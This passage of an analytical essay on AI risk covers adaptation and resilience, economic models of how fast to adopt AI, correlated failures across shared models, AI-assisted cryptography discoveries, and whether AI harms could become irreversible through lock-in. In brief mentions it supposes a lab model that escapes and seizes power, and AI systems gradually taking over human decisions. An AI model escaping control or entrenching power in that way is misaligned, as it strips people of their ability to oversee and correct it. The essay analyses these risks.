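Kapoor and colleagues classify opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many chief executives of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others recognize the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, if AI designs new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

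This is a sensible question, but it is in tension with the reassurance in the 2025 essay. Slow approval delays cures but also gives people time to discover harm. A government that removes such obstacles to get the benefits sooner will have less time to adapt, unless it also gets faster at detecting and correcting mistakes.

### Adapting to capabilities that have already spread

Most proposals for making AI safer concern the systems themselves. Developers can avoid building a dangerous capability, train a model to refuse harmful requests, or restrict who may use it. Bernardi, Greaves and their colleagues argue that these measures become harder to apply as training costs fall. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated \$4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling,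 governments would eventually have to police small companies and perhaps private citizens.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. They compare it to adapting to climate change, which means reducing the harm from warming that happens anyway, whereas cutting emissions tackles the problem at its source. A society can intervene at three points, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving away access to its computers:

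- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' contact details difficult to find, and governments can threaten punishment.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Employees can learn to recognise such emails, and the company can let very few of them open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after the attempt succeeds. If the company makes weapons, for instance, it can keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a foreign buyer of the stolen files.

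To keep adapting as AI changes, a society has to repeatedly identify new risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience.

They also explain how a failure to adapt might become an existential problem. AI may create difficulties faster than institutions can solve them, and some may become permanent if nobody deals with them early. In their example, disruption of the labour market leads to mass discontent and political instability, which would be harder to address than the early stages of automation. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that the instability would be permanent, and they present permanence only as a possibility.

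Adaptation also depends on working institutions. One proposed remedy for a loss of control is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from important positions, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. But this would help only if the agencies still had the power to do it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to lose both that power and the motive to use it.

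Narayanan and Kapoor also centre their policy on resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is impractical because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. It could also make society more fragile, since a weakness in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows.

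Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others are riskier, such as releasing powerful models openly, which would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these riskier measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. So even policymakers who choose adaptation have to assume something about how capable AI will become.

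It is also unclear what a resilient society should preserve. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), an attempt to measure resilience to advanced AI, describes a tension between coping, which keeps an existing system intact, and transformation, which may replace it with something better. A society that abandoned elections to keep up with AI might survive shocks very well, but many people would consider the change itself a catastrophe.

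### When slower adoption is worth the cost

If institutions need time, one obvious response is to adopt AI more slowly, but then people wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a mathematical model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* to work out when the delay is worth it.

In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which is called a disaster. In a disaster, it does damage in every sector that has adopted it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

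For a planner who cares about everyone's welfare, a sector should adopt the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$.
- $\alpha$ is how well the new technology suits the sector.
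- $\delta$ is the damage it does there after a disaster, per unit of quality.
- $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming.
- $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future.

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now, and the right side is its expected loss from a disaster that leaves it stuck with the new technology. If every sector could always switch back, $\eta$ would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive. In this model, speed is dangerous only because some decisions are irreversible.

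Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these figures, the formula implies that about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Most adoption comes late because the chance of a disaster takes time to fall, reaching about 3% after 40 years.

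If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. And when the benefits are growing very fast, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay gives up comparatively little. The result applies only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with less at stake, faster improvement is a reason for more adoption.

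This gives some support to the claim that wide deployment without governance is dangerous. Private companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen. But capability still matters in their model, because the damage is proportional to $Q_N$.

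The model fits existential risk less well. In it, a disaster reduces output instead of ending humanity, and does damage only in sectors that use the technology. A hospital could avoid a faulty diagnostic system by not buying it, but that would not protect it from an engineered virus. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out anything that would prevent misuse, and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented it.

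The model also assumes that society learns about the danger simply by waiting, however little it uses the technology, and this assumption makes an even bigger difference. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if people learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner, and the argument is stronger if people can reverse their decision. That seems right for a faulty customer-service system, but it is poor advice for a harm from which society cannot recover, because there would be no chance to apply what was learned.

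In practice people learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two and argue that a regulator should cap how fast a company can scale up a technology, adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. They assume that a company can never scale back down, and that it either cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success, so the regulator mainly has to worry about companies that go too fast. If a company knows something worrying and stays below the cap, society also benefits from its caution. The regulator can therefore set the cap from its own evidence, without finding out what the company knows.

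Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result. They also extend the model to a society that can make a technology safer over time, by building institutions or doing safety research, but where this becomes harder once the technology is widely used. Slower scaling then gives society time to fix problems as well as discover them. Their "scale" can mean either deployment or development, so the same argument could justify limits on training more capable models.

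### How much time societies have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and ends when that ability is widely available. The most advanced AI keeps getting more expensive to build, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Toner therefore thinks governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

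They could use the delay to help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment or prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it: keeping the most advanced models private for longer, and forecasting their abilities earlier. But she is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together within a few years. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect us from AI systems more capable than we are.

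Toner wrote that a task that once needed a world-class computing centre often becomes possible on a powerful laptop within a couple of years. By her account, models that anyone can download trail the most advanced private ones by months or years. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. Leaks can shorten the delay. Meta's language model Llama appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

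These delays suggest that a dangerous ability could become hard to contain within a few years of its first appearance, and perhaps much sooner. They don't directly measure the adaptation buffer, which can begin earlier if developers' tests give a warning before release. Based on such tests, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. A downloadable model may also need far more computing power than an ordinary criminal has.

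AI itself may give defenders some help. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity, because they can search their own systems for flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them. Google, for example, has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software. But once a flaw is found, people still have to write the repair and get users to install it. Toner warns that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could be extremely difficult, and Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

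Delays like these do not measure the gap $G(t)$ between capability and control, because the gap has no agreed unit. The gap widens whenever $C_{\text{AI}}$ grows faster than $C_{\text{control}}$, which is the adaptation view's main worry in mathematical form, but a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki also count only prevention in $C_{\text{control}}$ and treat recovery separately, so a country with weak safeguards but excellent emergency services would have a large gap even if it could recover from almost anything.

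In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes broader tests: whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months, and whether audits and incident reports reduce harm or harm grows faster than oversight. He notes that past upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, eventually became governable. That record is encouraging, but it comes from a civilisation that survived, and nuclear weapons could still prove ungovernable. There is little evidence on whether AI will become governable. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

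How much a delay of several months matters to civilisation depends on the kind of harm. A late software repair still works, although the losses in the meantime may be enormous, whereas a late vaccine can't help people who have already died. If a virus were contagious and lethal enough, a few months could decide whether civilisation recovered. A short adaptation buffer makes such delays more likely. Whether a failure would be permanent depends partly on how many people survive and what they can rebuild.

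The slow transfer of decisions to AI raises a different problem, because people could gradually lose the ability to take those decisions back. This could happen even if companies and governments adjusted smoothly at every step, with no backlog or emergency. Someone who measured only how quickly institutions adapted to AI would conclude that everything was going well.

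## Can wide deployment cause catastrophe without high capability?

Most imagined AI disasters involve systems that are very capable and widely deployed, so they can't show which factor causes the harm. Testing the disputed definition requires cases where only one factor is present.

| | Wide deployment | Narrow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | AI systems that outperform people do most of the work in companies and governments | A laboratory's unreleased model finds flaws in encryption, or escapes and seizes power |
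| Low capability | Hundreds of millions of people consult a biased chatbot, or thousands of institutions depend on one fragile model | One company plans its deliveries with an unreliable program |

A system has "low capability" here if it is no better than an ordinary worker at most tasks and would be little help to anyone planning an attack. If the disputed definition is right, wide deployment should be dangerous even when capability is low (the bottom row), and narrow deployment should be fairly safe even when capability is high (the top row). Gradual disempowerment can't settle the matter because it requires both high capability and wide deployment, with AI that outperforms people at most jobs and that most institutions have adopted.

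Like the seemingly harmless delivery program, a crude program that launched nuclear missiles whenever it mistook a flock of birds for an attack would have few users and little ability. It would resemble Marcus's idiot with the nuclear codes. Measured by number of users, its deployment would be narrow, although billions of lives would depend on its decisions. The missiles supply the destructive power, so a weak system can trigger a sudden catastrophe if people connect it to something already capable of causing one.

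### What a popular chatbot can do to a society

A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closest to isolating the effects of using modest systems widely. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) look for risks that exist only when many people use a particular model. EU law assumes that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and the study proposes a way to measure reach.

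In their threat model, a chatbot influences what information its users see and how that information is framed. The effect on each person is slight, but a popular model pushes millions in the same direction. Suppose a model changes the mind of one user in 200 on some political question. Nobody would notice this in a single conversation, but with 100 million users it would change 500,000 minds. If those people had consulted many unrelated advisers, the advisers' biases would have partly cancelled out.

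In examples from Röttger and colleagues, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or mislead people about climate change. It might also treat American customs as normal everywhere and so make other cultures more alike. Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases, not only the most advanced ones.

They conclude that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but that harms from reach are almost certainly happening already. The possible harms from the most capable models are more severe and include help with biological or nuclear weapons, but experts disagree about how likely they are. Harms from reach come mostly from ordinary use, so a company can't prevent them by catching malicious users.

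This conclusion is a judgement, since the study contains no experiment or simulation of how bad the harms could get. It is reasonable for direct effects, because a population with more prejudices or false beliefs can still change its mind. But it only covers what these harms could do alone. A popular model that argued against AI regulation could also weaken the institutions people would need to control a more dangerous system.

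The conclusion also depends on a narrow definition. By "reach", Röttger and colleagues mean the number of people who directly interact with a given model. Companies that offer the model would report three numbers each month:

- registered users who send it more than a set number of requests;
- internet addresses that do the same without registering;
- users who make more than a set number of requests through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model.

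Under the proposal, people would count as users only after using a model a set number of times, which should be more than one to exclude those who try it once. Companies would probably have to report once they had thousands of users, but reach would probably matter for systemic risk only in the millions. The proposal rules out surveys because people seldom know which version of a model they are using, and downloads and news coverage because those measure popularity more than use.

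People who only receive a model's decisions do not count toward its reach. Röttger and colleagues argue that counting them would put every internet user within reach of the major models and make the measure useless. Excluding them is sensible for a regulator who needs a number, but it makes reach a poor measure of deployment scale, because a bank that used one account to score ten million loan applications would count as one user.

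The study also leaves out two subjects on purpose: the disruption of labour markets, which comes from AI in general rather than a particular model, and the use of AI in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, where the danger depends on what the model does. The case for the scale claim is strongest in these areas. A faulty model in charge of the power grid might black out a city, which a biased answer can't do. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a popular chatbot could end civilisation by itself, but little evidence about a society that depends on AI to produce its electricity and food.

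Financial regulators have begun to examine one of these areas. In *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the European Systemic Risk Board (2025) announced a report on whether AI creates or amplifies systemic risk in finance. Its advisers recommended a measured response, possibly including changes to the rules that keep banks sound.

### When a thousand institutions fail on the same day

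Dependence on a shared system can be dangerous even if the system is at least as reliable as the alternatives. Suppose that 1,000 institutions each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they use unrelated systems, about ten fail each day. If they all use one model, and they fail only when it does, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99.

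| | Unrelated systems | Ten unrelated models, each used by 100 institutions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | over 99.99% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | $10^{-2000}$ | $10^{-20}$ | 1% |

Most real cases lie somewhere between complete independence and a single shared model. Let $X$ be the number of failures in a day, $n$ the number of institutions, $p$ the chance that each one fails, and $\rho$ the correlation between the failures of any two. Then

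$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the daily number typically is from ten. It is about 3 when $\rho$ is 0, 10 when $\rho$ is 0.01, 32 when $\rho$ is 0.1, and 99 when $\rho$ is 1. With so many institutions, even a correlation that would be hard to detect between two of them makes very bad days much more likely.

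Simultaneous failures usually do more harm than the same number spread over time. If ten hospitals lose their computers, others can take their patients, but if every hospital does, there is nowhere to send them. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected daily harm is about 110 units with unrelated systems and 10,000 with the shared model, roughly 91 times as much.

A shared model may still be the better choice if it is more reliable. If it failed on only 0.1% of days, the expected number of failures would fall from ten to one, and engineers would have one system to repair. Each institution might reasonably choose it without considering that its choice makes a general failure worse. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker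 but, because the failures coincide, leave society worse off than varied, less precise judgements would.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and machines at airlines, banks and hospitals crashed on the same day. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

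The outage supports the claim that scale can cause serious harm without high capability, since it didn't require an intelligent machine. It also shows that the number of users can be a poor guide to harm, since it affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers but disrupted several industries at once. But most of the affected organisations were working again within days. They still had their staff, their data and a working earlier version of the software.

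The imagined month-long failure of a widely used AI model would be harder to recover from, especially if companies had laid off the people who used to do the work. If the model ran food distribution or water treatment, many people could die. The failure would be an existential catastrophe only if something also stopped the survivors from returning to older methods or rebuilding, and there is no obvious way a faulty model would do that. It might set off a nuclear war or leave a country unable to contain an epidemic, as in a polycrisis, but then the harm would also depend on another hazard.

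### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several models is a remedy only if they don't fail together. If half of each model's 1% chance of failure came from a weakness that all ten models shared, the chance of all ten failing at once would be about 0.5%, instead of the $10^{-20}$ expected if they failed independently. The models could share a weakness even if the institutions bought them from different companies. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2022 that applications built on the same underlying model inherit its biases.

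Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often models from different developers make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

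In the set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time by chance. They agreed 60% of the time on average. In the larger set, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

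The newest of these models are from late 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But if the link with accuracy has continued, improvements in AI could make general failures more likely while making individual ones rarer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a varied selection of language models, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Similar rankings helped successful applicants in a second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person. These applicants received more offers and so tended to get jobs they preferred. The firms did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of making similar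 mistakes.

A more worrying result for safety is that a model used to grade weaker models overstated their accuracy, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A company that relies on one AI system to check another could therefore miss the errors they share, which are the ones most likely to affect everyone at once.

Models also resemble each other on tasks with no right answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's experimental finding that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This similarity is closer to the gradual cultural influence that Röttger's group describes than to a sudden failure.

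These similarities may partly reflect the questions and not the models. Suppose that two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their successes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the questions, since

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

But if 70% of the questions were so easy that any model could answer them, and the rest so hard that none could, the two would match every time, even if they had nothing else in common.

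Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data of this kind with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. They covered 72 models on the first set of questions and 451 on another. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models went from strongly similar to slightly dissimilar.

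Jo and colleagues' second experiment showed that this correction can also hide a real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models on their own, the models seemed to have almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, OpenAI's looked more and more alike. This happened because the method treats a mistake shared by every model in the sample as a sign that the question was hard. The same thing happened in a simpler test with 57 programs that predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000. The 40 programs of one type looked independent until the researchers added other types.

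When several models fail together, an institution that depends on them suffers much the same immediate harm whether the case was hard or the models shared a flaw. The cause matters for prevention, because a second supplier won't help with a problem that defeats every model, but a different kind of system might help if the models had all learned the same mistake from similar data. Neither group measured outages, and wrong answers on a multiple-choice test don't show that shared errors would cause a national emergency. Their results are evidence against assuming that ten available models would fail independently of one another.

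### A discovery without deployment

In November 2026 a model that the public could not use had effects far outside the laboratory. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found new results about lattice cryptography. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A large quantum computer could solve some of those used today, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare.

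Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. Three of them supported the security of lattice-based systems, and the fourth described a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattices that NIST's standards use. Anthropic had shared the results in advance with a panel of outside cryptographers, whose response was CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel explained that the attack's importance lies in how its cost grows. If a lattice is made of a fixed number of components of size $n$, the number of steps is roughly

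$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for a quantum attack, but it can still be enormous at the sizes people use. In an invented example, an old attack takes $2^n$ steps and a new one takes $n^{20\log_2 n}$. At $n = 65{,}536$, the new attack takes $2^{5120}$ steps and the old one $2^{65536}$. At $n = 256$, the size in NIST's standards, the new attack takes $2^{1280}$ steps and the old one only $2^{256}$.

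The real attack is similarly impractical. CIRG estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards, and called the scale of the attack "galactic". The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but did not know whether improvements would ever endanger real systems. It advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards. *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) reaffirmed confidence in the standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda called the result "completely theoretical" and took some comfort from the episode, reasoning that AI laboratories had looked for weaknesses in the standards and found nothing worse.

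The lattice results changed what experts believed about a technology that much of the internet uses, but they were not a catastrophe, or even a security breach. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

A discovery unrelated to the lattice papers had larger practical effects. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, again while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not publish the details. Three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, had said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but asked industry to upgrade its systems quickly.

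The response was unusually fast. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA then told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up immediately, and that eight large technology companies supported the effort. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027.

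These cases count against any version of the scale claim that requires AI to be widely used before it can affect a whole society, because a discovery can spread without the model that made it. If a criminal learned how to exploit one of the weaknesses, keeping the model private would no longer help.

Scale still mattered, but it was the wide use of cryptography rather than of AI. A flaw in an algorithm that only one company used would hardly have concerned the NSA. If risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, a capable model had revealed a hazard, and decades of wide use had already created the exposure. The panel recommended combining encryption methods with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery can't break them all. This advice reflects the same worry about correlated failure as the experiments with language models.

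The outcome still depends on governance, as someone who favours the disputed definition could point out. Little may happen if organisations replace the weak algorithms in time, but the damage could be severe if they don't. This supports the claim about governance but not the claim about scale, because the institutions have to respond to something that happened inside two laboratories. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the institutions are responding. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government would not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem were keeping quiet.

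The discoveries are much weaker evidence about existential catastrophe. An attacker who could read secret messages or forge digital signatures could do enormous damage, but would still need a way to turn it into a permanent collapse. The argument that a laboratory system could do so depends on the premises about takeover and engineered viruses, which nobody has tested in practice.

### Where scale and capability multiply

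A simple formula helps to separate the possible claims. Let $K$ stand for capability, $S$ for deployment scale and $R$ for the resulting risk:

$$R = aK + bS + mKS$$

The first term is the risk from capability even without wide use, the second is the risk from wide use even without high capability, and the third is the risk that requires both. Nobody can measure these quantities on a common scale, but the formula shows what each side has to deny. The disputed definition holds only if $b$ is large and the other two coefficients are close to zero. Someone who says that scale and capability simply multiply is claiming that only $m$ matters.

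There is some evidence for each term for serious harm short of an existential catastrophe. The CrowdStrike outage shows that $b$ is above zero. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that $a$ is too, although their harm is still only possible. For existential catastrophe, the term for scale alone has the least support, because it is unclear how a biased chatbot or a shared failure would prevent recovery. The argument for the capability term is more complete, but no direct evidence supports it.

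The term for both factors together is easiest to see in misuse. Consider again the 70 people, among 700 million users, who might share the aims of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders. Suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity with the system's help, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{70} \approx 6.8\%$$

Doubling the number of users raises this to about 13%, and so does doubling each person's chance of success.

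Capability and scale also increase each other. Companies are more willing to rely on a system that works well, and after a few reliable years they may dismiss the staff who could take over if it failed. Its failures then become rarer but more damaging. Hospitals widely adopted Epic's sepsis tool despite its poor performance, but poor performance does give people a reason to keep a doctor or an older system in place. A mediocre system is therefore unlikely to acquire as much control over a society as a very good one.

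Multiplying the number of people by each person's chance of success no longer approximates the risk once a system is capable enough. If each of the 70 people had a 50% chance of success, someone would almost certainly succeed. Cutting the number of users by 90% would leave seven such people and still a more than 99% chance that at least one succeeded. With the weaker system, the same cut would reduce the chance from 6.8% to 0.7%. Limits on deployment can therefore greatly reduce the risk from misuse of a moderately dangerous system, but they do very little if the system would let almost anyone succeed.

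## Is irreversibility or adaptation speed the better test of harm?

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 spread faster than anyone could respond, but most of the affected organisations were working again within days. A slow transfer of decisions to AI could give people decades to respond and still end with nobody able to take back control of them. People who judge harm by whether change outruns adaptation will therefore worry more about events like the outage, while those who judge it by irreversibility will worry more about the slow transfer. The disputed definition relies on irreversibility, so it matters what makes a change irreversible and how anyone could tell.

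### Three obstacles to going back

Some changes, such as deaths and human extinction, are physically impossible to reverse. Others could be reversed, but only at a prohibitive cost or over a very long time, as with rebuilding an industrial economy from ruins. And sometimes reversal would be cheap and technically easy, but nobody who wants it has the power to make it happen. For example, a law that a single vote could repeal may last for centuries if nobody with a vote objects to it.

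In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 environmental articles that made substantial use of these concepts and found that only about a quarter defined them. Some articles used "irreversible" for something final, such as the extinction of a species. Others used it relative to a period that people care about. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If an ice sheet took 5,000 years to grow back, its loss would be irreversible on the political horizon but not on the longer ethical one. Whether a 300-year dictatorship counts as irreversible also depends on the period chosen. Generations would live and die under it, but it would be brief compared with the future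 of a species that survived for another million years.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggests asking what it would cost to reverse a change, rather than whether anyone can. People can restore some lost forests, for example, at costs that range from high to prohibitive.

Reversing a change can be difficult partly because of what ecologists call hysteresis, where removing the cause of a change is not enough to restore the earlier state. Suppose a company replaces its accountants with an AI system that turns out to be unreliable. After switching the system off, the company has to find new accountants, and if every other company has also replaced theirs, few people will have trained for the job.

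One obstacle to reversing a change can lead to another. If nobody wants to go back for 20 years, the skills needed to do it disappear, and going back becomes expensive even if people later want to. In most AI scenarios short of extinction, the obstacles are cost, will and power, which people can change, so anyone who claims the harm is irreversible has to explain why they never would.

### How AI could make an institution last

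The best-developed explanation concerns lock-in, a state in which values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Regimes have usually ended because leaders died, successors disagreed, officials stopped obeying or rivals defeated them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can, could remove these causes of change.

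Their argument begins with how goals could be preserved. A written constitution needs interpreters, and each generation of judges may read it differently. An AI system that understood exactly what the founders wanted would not have to retire, and digital error correction could keep copies of it identical for as long as the computers ran. If later systems began to drift from the original goals, the institution could check them against a stored copy. Copies in many places would survive a local disaster.

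The institution would also need to enforce its goals. AI workers, police and soldiers who shared those goals would not rebel, and no rival could threaten an institution with overwhelming power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

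This is a claim about what would be technically feasible, not a forecast. It also assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, even in circumstances nobody foresaw. If they can't, the institution may fail, or it may preserve a mistake.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill's summary of his later work on the subject, adds other ways that choices made this century could have very persistent effects. They include a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to modify themselves. For example, an immortal dictator would not need a successor, and people who could edit their own motives might remove any wish to reconsider. MacAskill is not very confident that such events will happen, but he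 thinks they are likely enough that steering them in better directions is very valuable.

Lock-in theory gives the clearest account of how harm from AI could last almost forever without killing everyone, but the account depends on very capable AI. A mediocre system could not interpret a constitution without supervision for a year, let alone a million years. This is a problem for the disputed definition, because anyone who makes irreversibility the test of existential harm and also denies that machine intelligence is the danger has to find another explanation for why the harm would be permanent.

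### Whether chatbots can lock in beliefs

One candidate for irreversible harm requires only ordinary chatbots with many users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's opinions from data, repeat them to users, and learn the reinforced opinions again. Users take the chatbot for an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice. The group could eventually become confident of something false and stop responding to evidence against it.

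Qiu and colleagues express this as a mathematical model in which one AI system and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each of them keeps making noisy measurements of it. The users report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and tells everyone the result. The group never settles on the true value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

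A user's opinion reaches the AI with weight $\lambda_1$ and comes back with weight $\lambda_2$, and this happens through all $N-1$ users at once. If the product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below 1, this feedback weakens with each round and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If the product is above 1, the feedback grows until it overwhelms the evidence. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross that threshold. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the model with a product of 0.9, the group converged on the truth. With a product of 1.1, it settled on a false value in all 15 runs.

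Here, "false" means any value other than the exact truth, and the theorem does not establish how far off the group will be. Because the earliest measurements influence the group the longest, a group that started out roughly right may stay roughly right. The group's certainty is more worrying, because it prevents later evidence from correcting the group's belief.

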